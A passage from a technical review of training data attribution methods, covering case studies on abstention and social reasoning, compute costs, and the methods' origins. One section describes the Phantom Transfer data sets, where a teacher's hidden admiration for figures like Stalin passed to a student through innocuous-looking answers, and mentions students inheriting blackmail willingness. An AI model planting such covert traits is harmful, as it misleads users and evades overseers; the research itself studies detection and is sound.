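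Luo and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with simpler ways of choosing which of OLMo2-1B's training examples to rewrite. EK-FAC produced the largest lasting changes in abstention. Most of the alternatives, which included TRAK, plain gradient dot products and unit-length gradients, had effects much closer to those of random selection. EK-FAC's lead over the dot product is direct evidence that curvature helped, but it comes from one small model and one behaviour. The comparison also didn't include text search or asking a language model to find unanswerable questions.

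Ignoring the sign of the EK-FAC scores also worked well. The method may therefore have been better at finding questions relevant to abstention than at predicting whether the original answers encouraged it.

Deletion probably failed in Luo and colleagues' experiment partly because removing 2.5% of the examples left many others that taught the same thing. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, half of each data set was bad, so filtering could remove much of the trait's source. The size of the deletion can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dai, Zhou and colleagues also removed 2.5% of the training sentences in their grammar experiment, and accuracy fell. They trained their models from scratch, whereas Luo and colleagues' models may have learned during pretraining when to abstain, which changes to the fine-tuning data can't undo.

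### Mapping a capability onto 576 kinds of text

Pretraining data is harder to study because few developers release it. The research institute Ai2 released the pretraining data for OLMo3-7B, and Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used it in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* to find out which kinds of text support the model's social reasoning. They considered the scores for single documents too noisy, so they sorted documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats (such as "social life, question-and-answer forum"), and averaged the scores in each bin.

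They sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, 5.68 million in total out of 1.26 billion, and scored them with TrackStar. If the errors in the scores were independent, averaging 10,000 scores would make the noise 100 times smaller. Averaging would not remove an error shared by the whole bin, such as one caused by the method favouring a certain format.

The queries came from four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge covers reasoning about science, and two parts of MMLU cover knowledge of social science and of science and technology. SocialIQA's 576 bin scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other test, while those of the other three had correlations of at least 0.53 with one another. Literature, social life and customer support had a positive average influence only on SocialIQA. Technical documentation had the most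 positive influence on the other three tests.

Much of this contrast comes from one bin, customer-support texts about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA and far below the mean for both parts of MMLU. The squares of the 576 standardised scores add up to 576, so this bin makes up 256/576, or 44%, of the variation in the SocialIQA profile. It also adds about 0.67 to the averages for literature and for customer support, each of which covers 24 bins. The positive result for social life doesn't depend on this bin.

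To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it forget chosen documents. For each topic, they made the model forget either the most influential documents or random documents on the same topic, and compared how much accuracy fell. Forgetting the influential documents clearly reduced accuracy more on SocialIQA. The evidence for a larger drop was weak on MMLU's science and technology questions, and the other two tests showed no significant extra loss. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents typically reduced accuracy slightly more.

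Both sets of documents always had the same topic, so this comparison tests whether the scores identify important documents within a topic, not whether they rank the right topics highest. The positive result for SocialIQA therefore supports the scores for individual documents, which the study had set aside as too noisy, more directly than it supports the map of 576 bins. The comparison's only alternative was random selection, so it can't show whether a text search or a topic classifier would have found equally important documents.

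Ai2's account of the study, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace*, warns against reading the results as a recipe for improving social reasoning by adding literature to the training data. Unlearning is another reason for caution, because a model made to forget a text may differ from one that never trained on it.

### Traits that a reader can't see in the data

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can pass on unwanted traits along with abilities. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites earlier work in which students acquired a teacher's negative emotion, willingness to blackmail or political censorship. Filtering out the documents that obviously showed a trait didn't always prevent students from acquiring it.

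Rosser and colleagues consider a language-model judge a good attribution method when a behaviour is obvious in the documents. The judge reads each document and rates how clearly it shows the behaviour, without any gradients or retraining. Jiao and colleagues similarly found that a ready-made safety classifier was better than the attribution methods at locating unsafe examples. A judge has much less evidence to use when each document looks ordinary and the trait appears only as slight differences across thousands of them.

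To study this harder case, Rosser and colleagues used the Phantom Transfer data sets, in which researchers had planted a trait. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, describes the set-up and results. A teacher model instructed to admire Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom answered ordinary prompts, and a student model was trained on the answers. Both models were Gemma 3 12B. The answers contained no overt references to the subject, yet the student came to share the admiration. Each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart from a teacher without the instruction.

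The first task was to discover the trait without knowing what to look for. Rosser and colleagues' method, GradDiff, returned features whose labels related to British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, one for each of the four subjects. A similar method based on activations gave less recognisable labels.

The second task was to find the responsible documents once the trait was known. Of the existing methods, the language-model judge and MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reduced the trait most. Replacing documents with their clean counterparts generally worked better than deleting them, even when the documents were chosen at random. Rosser and colleagues also introduced SwapMagic, a version of MAGIC for choosing these replacements. The table gives Barlark's figures for how often the student mentioned the planted subject. The rate for the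 poisoned data was 63% before any replacement.

| Method of choosing documents | 1% of poisoned documents replaced with clean ones | Half of clean documents replaced with poisoned ones |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random | 61% | 0% |

Replacing the 1% of documents that SwapMagic chose halved the rate, so the signal was spread unevenly across the data. The judge could identify some of the important documents but missed many that a gradient through training could find. Starting from the clean data, poisoning a random half had no effect, while poisoning the half that SwapMagic chose was slightly worse than using all the poisoned documents. The trait evidently depended much more on which documents were poisoned than on how many.

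Rosser and colleagues describe the task as unrealistically favourable, because the effects of changes to this training run were unusually easy to predict. Their methods were also slow and expensive, and preliminary tests in more realistic settings gave negative results. So far, the work shows that attribution can find a signal a reader would miss, but it has not shown this for traits that arise by accident.

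### Practical value without a ranking

A developer who wants a safer model may not need accurate predictions of each example's effect. A method is useful if altering the examples it selects changes the behaviour more than altering random ones would, without harming the model too much in other ways. Vector Filter met this standard on the OpenAssistant data, although it does not estimate how the model would behave if trained on different data. EK-FAC also met it in work by Luo and colleagues, despite failing to predict the effects of deleting examples.

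The same standard makes methods hard to rank, because each result depends on what the researchers did with the selected examples. If Luo and colleagues had tested only deletion, EK-FAC would have looked ineffective. A failed intervention may mean that the method chose the wrong examples, that other examples compensated for the change, or that the behaviour came from an earlier stage of training.

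The studies also compared different methods. The reported results for Phantom Transfer, for example, include a language-model judge but not EK-FAC, while Luo and colleagues tested EK-FAC but no judge. A method that did best in one study would therefore not necessarily do best in another, especially when the behaviour, the share of data altered and the stage of training also all differ.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a harmful behaviour that arose naturally while OLMo 2 was learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its researchers ranked the pairs with several methods. For each method, they either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, then repeated this stage of training. Applying both changes to the same ranking helps to separate the effect of which pairs were chosen from the effect of how they were changed. Using a natural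 behaviour also makes the comparison more representative, because a method may succeed on a planted behaviour only because its signal is unusually clear.

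## What each method costs

One full training run of the model is a convenient unit for comparing how much compute attribution methods use. Retraining methods use many runs. Gradient methods use gradient passes, which compute a separate gradient for every training example. A gradient pass takes slightly more compute than one epoch (a single trip through the data during training), so for a model trained for *E* epochs it takes about 1/*E* of a run. Developers usually pretrain language models for about one epoch, so a gradient pass over the whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining.

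The table separates the computation needed to set up each method from the computation needed for each new query. *N* is the number of training examples. The entries for TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC apply when compressed training gradients are stored; otherwise, each new batch of queries needs another gradient pass.

| Method | Set-up, in training runs | Each new query | Main storage |
|---|---|---|---|
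| Leave-one-out retraining | *N*, times the number of seeds | Evaluation on every model | Up to *N* models per seed |
| Datamodels | Number of models × share of data each trains on | Evaluation on every model, then a regression | All the models, unless the queries are known in advance |
| TracIn | 1/*E* per checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint | Checkpoints, compressed gradients |
| TRAK | 1/2 + 1/*E* per model, if each trains on half the data | One gradient per model | Compressed gradients for every model |
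| EK-FAC | Curvature fit + 1/*E* | One gradient, multiplied by the inverse curvature | 3 to 5.25 times the weights analysed, compressed gradients |
| MAGIC | None | 3 to 5 training runs | Some intermediate states of training |
| BM25 | None | A text search | A word index |

EK-FAC's storage depends on each layer's shape. The higher figure applies where the numbers of inputs and outputs differ by a factor of four, as they do in many MLP layers.

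### The pass over the training data

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues estimated that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost millions of dollars. Fitting EK-FAC's curvature approximation also takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once per model. Gradient similarity skips this fitting step but still requires computing gradients for the whole corpus.

The saving is therefore small when there is a lot of data to search. On a very small language model, Bao and colleagues took 1.17 hours to fit EK-FAC and 3.6 seconds to score 500 training passages for one query. At that speed, scoring about 590,000 passages would take as long as the fit. For a corpus of hundreds of millions of passages, the fit would take well under 1% of the total time, if fitting and scoring times grow at the same rate with model size.

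Searching less of the data saves much more compute. Grosse and colleagues' text filter leaves 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens per query, or about 5 million tokens. For a model pretrained on 160 billion tokens, like the one Chang and colleagues studied, computing gradients for those sequences would take about 0.003% of the compute used in a training run. An unfiltered scan of 10 million sequences would take about 3%, but one scan can serve many queries. The two approaches use the same amount of compute at 1,000 queries.

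Storing the gradients avoids repeating the pass, but this is practical only if they are compressed. At two bytes per number, the full gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages would take up almost 6 million terabytes. Compressing each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers would reduce this to about 48 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues point out that loading full gradients from disk is slower than computing them again.

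### How many queries justify a datamodel

Datamodels take a great deal of compute to set up but little for each new query, while MAGIC needs no set-up but starts again for every query. Fitting datamodels to 10,000 models, each trained on half the data, would take as much compute as 5,000 full training runs, assuming that training on half the data takes half the compute. If MAGIC takes the equivalent of 4 full runs per query, the same compute would produce MAGIC scores for 1,250 queries. The table shows how the comparison changes under other assumptions.

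| Models | Share of data | Cost in full runs | MAGIC queries at 3 runs each | At 4 runs | At 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 333 | 250 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 1,667 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 75% | 7,500 | 2,500 | 1,875 | 1,500 |
| 300,000 | 50% | 150,000 | 50,000 | 37,500 | 30,000 |

Running MAGIC on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 40,000 runs, which is eight times the compute needed to train 10,000 models on half the training data each. But the original datamodels study trained 300,000 such models, which took enough compute to run MAGIC on the whole test set more than three times.

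These figures compare methods that measure different things, because datamodels describe the average model and MAGIC describes one particular model. Averaging MAGIC over ten seeds would lower the 1,250 queries to 125.

Datamodels also compare better with MAGIC on clock time than on number of runs. Ilyas and colleagues reported that training a model on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds, so training 10,000 models would take about 47 hours on one processor. Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes for one MAGIC query on CIFAR-10, so about 190 queries would take the same time. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks.

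MAGIC may also need the compute of more than 5 training runs per query when training is very long, because the REPLAY algorithm behind it takes on the order of *T* + *T* log *T* steps for a training run of *T* steps. The logarithm is about twice as large for a million steps as for the 600 steps of Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run.

At pretraining scale, datamodels are the most expensive option apart from leave-one-out retraining. If one pretraining run cost $1 million, training 10,000 models on half the data each would cost $5 billion. A gradient pass that could serve hundreds of queries would cost about $1 million. A single MAGIC query would cost about $4 million if MAGIC worked for pretraining, which nobody has shown. Datamodels might also require more models as the corpus grows, because single examples tend to matter less in larger data sets and smaller effects take more models to detect.

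### Measured times

Bao and colleagues timed several methods on their small language model. The time for each query covers 500 candidate passages.

| Method | Set-up | Each query |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | None | 1.25 hours |
| Conjugate gradients | None | 15 minutes |
| Arnoldi iteration | 3.4 hours | 3.9 minutes |
| Gradient dot product | None | 5.8 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
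| TRAK | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

EK-FAC takes less total time than LiSSA even for a single query, and less than conjugate gradients for five or more. TRAK's set-up includes training several models, so its total time would match EK-FAC's only after about 18,000 queries. The dot product took longer per query than EK-FAC even though it requires less arithmetic, so some of these differences must come from the software.

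Ilyas and Engstrom found a different order on CIFAR-10. For one query, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, which implies 5 to 25 hours each. Their running times hardly rise with more queries, so MAGIC would stop being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

EK-FAC's slowness in this test is surprising, because the network trained for 12 epochs and a gradient pass should have taken only about a twelfth as long as training. Ilyas and Engstrom report that the curvature approximation seemed to take most of the time. For a network that trains in a few minutes, a slow implementation of that step can easily take longer than training.

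EK-FAC compared much better with MAGIC on a larger model. In their grammar study, Dai and colleagues used 190 hours on L40S processors, or 38 hours per model, to fit EK-FAC for five language models and score 2.4 million sentences for 15 constructions. Training one of these models took a median of 23 hours on an H100, a faster processor. At 3 to 5 runs per query, MAGIC would have needed at least 69 H100-hours for one construction on one model, and about 5,000 to 9,000 for all 75 combinations. EK-FAC would therefore have needed less compute even for a single query.

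### The cost of checking the results

Dai and colleagues spent far more compute on testing EK-FAC's rankings than on producing them. They trained five original models and another 270 to test the effect of removing sentences. This took about 5,700 H100-hours, 30 times as many hours as the attribution. Interrupted and replaced runs took another 270 H100-hours.

Dai and colleagues would have saved only about 3% of their total processor hours by using a method that required no compute. The choice between curvature and plain gradient similarity therefore hardly affects the compute budget of a study that checks its results by retraining. It matters much more to someone who only wants the rankings and relies on earlier tests. Dai and colleagues say that retraining at a larger scale would be infeasible with their compute budget.

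Testing with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) also takes a lot of compute. Training on 100 random halves of the data with five seeds each is equivalent to 250 full training runs. But researchers can share the retrained models, since they can use the same ones to test any attribution method. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) took the 50 retrained models for each of their tests from the *dattri* library.

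### Small models as stand-ins

Another way to save compute is to trace a smaller model and assume that the data affects the larger one in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models of different sizes on ten data sets, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. They then checked whether the data sets that gave a small model a low loss on a test also did so for a 760-million-parameter model.

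A model with 57 million parameters predicted the larger model's losses well on most tests. It took 175 times less compute to train, because it had about 13 times fewer parameters and trained on proportionally less text. Its losses explained at least 97% of the variation in the larger model's losses on four of the six tests, 89% on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, and 65% on SQuAD, a reading test. Small models often helped predict the larger model's losses even when their own answers were no better than guesses. When the small model used 370 times less compute than the larger one, the predictions were poor on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

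These comparisons involve only ten training sets and large changes in the data, such as replacing Wikipedia with books. Tracing one output to individual texts is a harder test. The most influential texts in Grosse and colleagues' study changed with model size, so a small model used in place of a large one might correctly identify a useful data source but miss the texts that matter most to the large model.

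Khaddaj and colleagues also used TRAK scores from small image classifiers to predict how larger ones would respond to changes in the training data. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from a network 1,000 times smaller. Both values are low, partly because of training noise. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that a better attribution method might lose more accuracy with small networks.

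Khaddaj and colleagues saved less compute when they used small language models to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data always gave much better results than random data, but the researchers report that the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's.

### Attribution without access to the model

Outsiders often have to use a stand-in because the developer hasn't released the target model. Zhang and colleagues tested how closely the stand-in must resemble the target. The table shows how well TRAK scores from various networks predicted the behaviour of ResNet-9, an image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs.

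| Stand-in | Parameters relative to the target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

A stand-in's similarity in design to the target mattered more than its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution is feasible for someone who knows the target's type of architecture but not its exact settings. The ResNet-18 result suggests that this isn't always enough, since ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as the target but did worse than a plain convolutional network. Training the stand-ins to imitate the target's outputs barely helped, so querying a model is a poor substitute for knowing its design.

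The same pattern appeared for GPT-2. A version with two-thirds of the parameters had an LDS of 0.16, close to the full model's 0.17, while a version with 3% of the parameters scored 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid training altogether. TRAK scores computed from GPT-2 before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18 for the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.16 for scores computed after fine-tuning. Even randomly initialised networks gave better-than-chance scores. Such scores could help choose data without first training on it. But they can't reflect anything specific to one finished model, so they are less suitable for explaining why that model behaved as it did.

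All of these experiments require access to the training data, which is often the harder thing to obtain for the most advanced commercial models. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) identify developers' reluctance or inability to share training data as the main obstacle to public attribution tools. They suggest that developers could name the sources of influential texts without releasing the texts.

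### Estimates for frontier models

Cheng and colleagues also estimated in June 2024 how much compute and storage attribution would need for the most capable models of the time. They assumed about 100 billion parameters and tens of billions of training sequences. Computing compressed gradients for all the data would take about as much compute as one epoch of training. Storing 16,384 numbers for each of 60 billion sequences, at one byte per number, would take about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). Storing the 65,536 numbers per sequence that Chang and colleagues used, at two bytes per number, would take about 8 petabytes.

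Each query would then require computing one compressed gradient and searching for the closest matches. Cheng and colleagues expect an approximate search to take time proportional to the logarithm of the number of sequences. They expect this to be slower than generating the model's answer but feasible for a large company.

A developer could avoid the extra pass by saving compressed gradients during pretraining. These gradients would be computed at the model's intermediate parameters, whereas the influence formula uses gradients at the final parameters. TracIn uses intermediate gradients, but it also needs the query's gradient at the same points in training, so the developer would have to keep checkpoints too.

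Cheng and colleagues expected efficient and accurate attribution for frontier models to take two to five years, depending on funding and the number of researchers. That would be between mid-2026 and mid-2029. Chang and colleagues have searched a full corpus, but only for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The compute and storage estimate is more certain than the accuracy estimate. Cheng and colleagues said that nobody knew how much compression would reduce accuracy at this scale, and that there was no good way to measure it. Retraining a frontier model 250 times for an LDS test would take far more compute than the attribution itself.

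### Research labour

Papers on attribution rarely report working hours, so the labour behind each method can't be compared reliably. Author counts are a poor substitute because they leave out the earlier work a method builds on. Grosse and colleagues' paper has 17 authors and the MAGIC paper has two, but MAGIC depends on an algorithm from an earlier paper with six authors, and Grosse and colleagues also took their curvature approximation from earlier work.

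Published software can spare later users much of this work. Dai and colleagues ran EK-FAC with the Kronfluence package and used AI assistants to help write their code. Bao and colleagues couldn't compare their method with SOURCE because no implementation was available. Before applying MAGIC to a new training procedure, users may have to find a version of the procedure that is smooth enough.

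## What the newer methods took from the classical theory

Most papers on attribution name the sources of their ideas, which helps in judging whether the empirical methods would exist, and would have been good enough, if influence functions had never reached deep learning.

Theory here covers three bodies of work. Classical statistics studies how an estimate depends on its data. Optimisation theory studies how to find the lowest point of a function, and when gradients reliably lead to it. Theories of deep learning try to explain how networks learn. The deep learning theory that matters most for attribution is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues proposed in 2018. It describes very wide networks as training almost as if they were linear in their parameters.

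| Ingredient | Original purpose | Field | Where attribution uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one observation | Checking statistical estimates | Classical statistics | Influence functions |
| Inverse-Hessian formula | Checking statistical estimates | Classical statistics | Influence functions, TRAK |
| Fast Hessian products | Training neural networks | Optimisation | Influence functions, metagradients |
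| Kronecker factors | Training neural networks faster | Optimisation | EK-FAC, SOURCE |
| First-order effect of a training step | General | Calculus | TracIn |
| Regression on subsets | Studying black-box functions | Statistics, separately from influence functions | Datamodels |
| Linearised network | Explaining how wide networks learn | Deep-learning theory | TRAK |
| Metagradients | Tuning training settings | Optimisation | MAGIC |

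### The question, the formula and the tools

Koh and Liang took their question and their formula from statistics. They asked how a prediction would change without one training point, and they credited Cook and Weisberg with the technique and the inverse-Hessian expression. The question is older than influence functions, since the ordinary jackknife was already based on it.

Statisticians had the formula decades before 2017, but machine learning researchers made little use of it. The closest earlier work that Koh and Liang knew of was a 2016 method for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. They named the computation required for second derivatives as one obstacle. They overcame it with tools from optimisation, combining Barak Pearlmutter's fast 1994 method for multiplying a vector by the Hessian with solvers from research on training models.

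James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC, which approximates curvature with Kronecker factors, in 2015 to speed up training, and other researchers added the eigenvalue correction in 2018 for the same purpose. In one respect the approximation suits attribution better than training, because an optimiser has to keep updating its curvature estimate as the parameters change, whereas an influence calculation needs only one estimate, for the finished model. Grosse and colleagues therefore say that the matrix inversions add substantial computation in optimisation but an inconsequential amount for influence functions.

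EK-FAC uses techniques from optimisation research to make a calculation from classical statistics feasible. Grosse worked on both K-FAC and its application to influence functions, so combining the two may have depended on someone who knew both fields.

### TracIn and datamodels

Garima and colleagues say the fundamental theorem of calculus inspired TracIn. The theorem expresses the difference between a function's values at two points as a sum of small changes along the path between them. TracIn does the same for the change in the query's loss during training.

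The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn the counterpart of Integrated Gradients for training examples. Integrated Gradients explains a prediction by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, which divides the change in output among the input's features. Mukund Sundararajan co-wrote the papers that introduced both methods, so TracIn more likely came from Integrated Gradients than from robust statistics. In the TracIn paper, Garima and colleagues mention Cook and Weisberg's book only in an appendix that describes a rival method.

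Garima and colleagues also rejected the question that influence functions answer. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the methods it covers before TracIn all define influence by a change to the training set, whereas TracIn divides what happened in the actual training run among the training examples. But Garima and colleagues took their main test, finding mislabelled examples, from earlier work, including Koh and Liang's.

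Datamodels came from surrogate modelling, a standard way to study a complicated function by fitting a simpler one to its inputs and outputs. Ilyas and colleagues compare their method with LIME, which explains an image classifier by varying parts of an image while the model stays fixed. Datamodels instead keep the image fixed and vary the training data.

Feldman and Zhang's empirical influence provides an indirect link to influence functions. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, as the number of models grows, an unpenalised regression on random halves of the data gives the same scores as empirical influence, up to a constant factor. In the earlier bobsled example, regressing success on whether a model had trained on the photograph gives a slope of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is the empirical influence.

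The two groups were also in direct contact, since Zhang and Feldman gave Ilyas and colleagues 5,000 trained models. But Feldman and Zhang's estimates predicted model outputs considerably worse than datamodels did. Ilyas and colleagues examined three possible reasons, none of which came from the theory of influence functions: the lasso penalty, the larger number of models, and the use of margins instead of right-or-wrong outcomes.

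### TRAK's three sources

Park and colleagues borrowed more openly and from several fields for their method, TRAK. Their scoring formula, based on a single Newton step, comes from Daryl Pregibon's 1981 work on logistic regression. For compression, they relied on a 1984 theorem about random projections by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss. The "K" in TRAK stands for "kernel" and refers to the neural tangent kernel.

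TRAK uses Pregibon's formula to turn gradients into scores, so it would not exist in its present form without classical statistics. The kernel theory is less essential, because Park and colleagues obtain their linear model from an ordinary first-order approximation around the trained parameters. The theory gives a reason to hope that this approximation is accurate, but it assumes infinitely wide networks, and real networks are finite.

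### The separate origin of metagradients

MAGIC's main calculation came from research on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) applied the chain rule backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the finished model's loss depends on thousands of these settings at once.

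Memory was the main difficulty, because the chain rule requires every intermediate state of training. Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the states by running training in reverse. Rounding discards a little information at each step, which would make the reversal fail, so they saved only the discarded digits. With a common optimiser setting, this cut memory use by a factor of 200.

Maclaurin and colleagues also treated the training data as another set of hyperparameters, and pointed out that the same method gives gradients with respect to how the data is weighted. When the output is the loss on a query, that gradient is the influence function. They published this two years before Koh and Liang's paper and cited neither Hampel nor Cook and Weisberg. However, they demonstrated the method for a different purpose, adjusting the pixels of ten initially blank images until a network trained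 on them did well on 10,000 real handwritten digits.

Research on hyperparameters had also produced the inverse-Hessian formula. Maclaurin and colleagues cite papers from 1998 onwards that give gradients for regularisation settings when training has converged exactly to a local minimum. Let *h* be any setting that appears in the training loss *R*. Differentiating the condition *∇R* = 0 with respect to *h* gives

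*dθ/dh = −H⁻¹ ∂(∇R)/∂h*.

If *h* is the strength of a penalty, this formula can be used to tune it. If *h* is extra weight on an example *z*, then *∂(∇R)/∂h* is *∇L(z)*, and the formula gives the influence function.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made metagradients practical for large models. It introduced REPLAY, the algorithm that MAGIC uses, as a way to choose training data, set learning rates and construct data that damages a model. REPLAY repeats parts of training instead of reversing them, because even plain gradient descent isn't reversible in general.

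They found that the metagradients of standard training runs were often infinite or otherwise unhelpful. To fix this, they borrowed the concept of smoothness from optimisation theory . Engstrom and colleagues measure it with three training runs. If *f(w)* is the output for settings *w*, and *v* is a direction in which to change them by a small amount *h*, the measure is

*|f(w + 2hv) − 2f(w + hv) + f(w)| / h²*.

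If the three outputs are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the slope is constant and the measure is zero. If they are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.7, the slope reverses, and a gradient calculated at the starting point would be a poor guide. Engstrom and colleagues use this measure to find versions of a training procedure that have useful metagradients.

Ilyas and Engstrom then applied REPLAY to the weights of training examples and identified the result as the influence function. They credit the influence function to Hampel, whose 1974 article they misdate to 1947, and cite Maclaurin and colleagues among the sources for calculating it. The method of calculation came almost entirely from optimisation research and automatic differentiation, a software technique for differentiating programs. The idea of reading the derivative as a prediction about removing data came from classical statistics.

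### How retraining changed the theory-based methods

The linear datamodeling score went the other way, from an empirical method to the theory-based ones. Park and colleagues based it on datamodels because they were dissatisfied with the existing tests. Inspecting the top-ranked examples was subjective, measuring true leave-one-out effects took too much computation, and finding mislabelled data depended too much on the details of the task. The papers introducing SOURCE and MAGIC, which both estimate derivatives, use the score as their main test.

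Ilyas and Engstrom also adopted the datamodel as a way to describe what an influence function predicts. They write the predicted output for data weights *w* as

*f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)*,

where *f(1)* is the output when every weight is 1. Removing example *i* sets *wᵢ* to 0 and so subtracts its derivative. This has the same form as a linear datamodel, except that the coefficients are derivatives at the full data set instead of the results of a regression.

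Retraining experiments also affected the design of influence methods. Grosse and colleagues argue against the common shortcut of using only the last layer, citing Feldman and Zhang's evidence that a single layer misses much of an example's influence. They also chose to estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) because earlier tests had shown that influence estimates were a poor match for the results of retraining without the example.

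### What might have happened without influence functions

Citations are weak evidence of whether the newer methods would have been developed without the classical theory. Researchers write their introductions after a method works, and they may cite a paper because they used it, because it is related or because readers expect it. They can also absorb an idea without citing anyone. Independent discovery is better evidence, because it shows that the idea could be reached another way. But it doesn't show when, or whether, someone working on attribution would have reached it that way.

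The classical theory was necessary. TracIn and datamodels both appeared after Koh and Liang had made scoring every training example for a single prediction a recognised problem in deep learning. Even if both methods had appeared anyway, they might not have been enough, because datamodels take too much computation for large models and TracIn is much less accurate. TRAK used a formula from classical statistics to come close to the accuracy of datamodels with far less computation. MAGIC needs no such formula, but it appeared only in 2025 and has to replay training for each query.

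This argument is stronger for classical statistics as a whole than for influence functions. Park and colleagues could have found Pregibon's formula in the literature on logistic regression even if Koh and Liang had never written their paper.

**The theory supplied a vocabulary for methods that would have come anyway.** Calculus was enough for TracIn, regression was enough for datamodels, and metagradients already existed. Even the inverse Hessian could have come from elsewhere. Besides the derivation from hyperparameter tuning, there is a route through TracIn. Garima and colleagues say that their formula should change to match the optimiser, and they mention Newton's method as an example. A Newton step on example *z* changes the parameters by *−ηH⁻¹∇L(z)*, so it lowers the query's loss by about

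*η ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*.

With *η* = 1/*n*, this is the influence estimate of how much removing *z* would raise the query's loss. Someone applying TracIn to a network trained with K-FAC could have arrived at something close to Grosse and colleagues' method without reading any robust statistics, but they would have had no obvious reason to use the same formula for a network trained with an ordinary optimiser.

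The long delays also count against this position. Fast Hessian products had been available since 1994 and the hyperparameter formula since about 1998, but Koh and Liang knew of no earlier use of influence functions on neural networks like theirs. Maclaurin and colleagues mentioned data weights but demonstrated something else. The classical question may have mattered because researchers could use it to identify which of the many possible derivatives was worth computing.

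**Theoretical and empirical work corrected each other.** Retraining tests showed that influence functions didn't predict what researchers had assumed they did, which led to the PBRF and then to SOURCE. Theory, in turn, explained what datamodel coefficients measure and why gradient similarity becomes less accurate as training goes on. Andrew Ilyas worked across both areas, on datamodels, TRAK, REPLAY and MAGIC.

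This position best fits the published record from 2022 onwards, but it describes how the field developed, not whether the classical theory was necessary. TracIn, datamodels and metagradients have other sources, so they would probably exist in some form without influence functions. It is harder to see how researchers would otherwise have found an accurate method that handles many queries with little compute, because TRAK and EK-FAC both multiply gradients by an inverse curvature matrix, a step taken from classical statistics.
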